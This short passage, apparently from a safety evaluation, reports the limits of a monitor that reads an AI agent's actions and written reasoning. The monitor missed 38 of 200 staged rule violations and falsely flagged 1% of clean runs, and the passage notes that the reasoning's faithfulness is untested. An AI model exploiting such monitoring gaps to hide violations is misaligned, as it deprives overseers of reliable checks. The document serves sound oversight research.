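> The monitor read the agent's actions and written reasoning and flagged nothing, but this does not show that the agent followed the rules. In tests with 200 staged violations, the monitor missed 38, and it wrongly flagged 1% of the clean runs. The developers do not know whether these rates hold in real use. They also have not tested whether the agent's actions depended on what it wrote, and they do not know how the network produces its reasoning.
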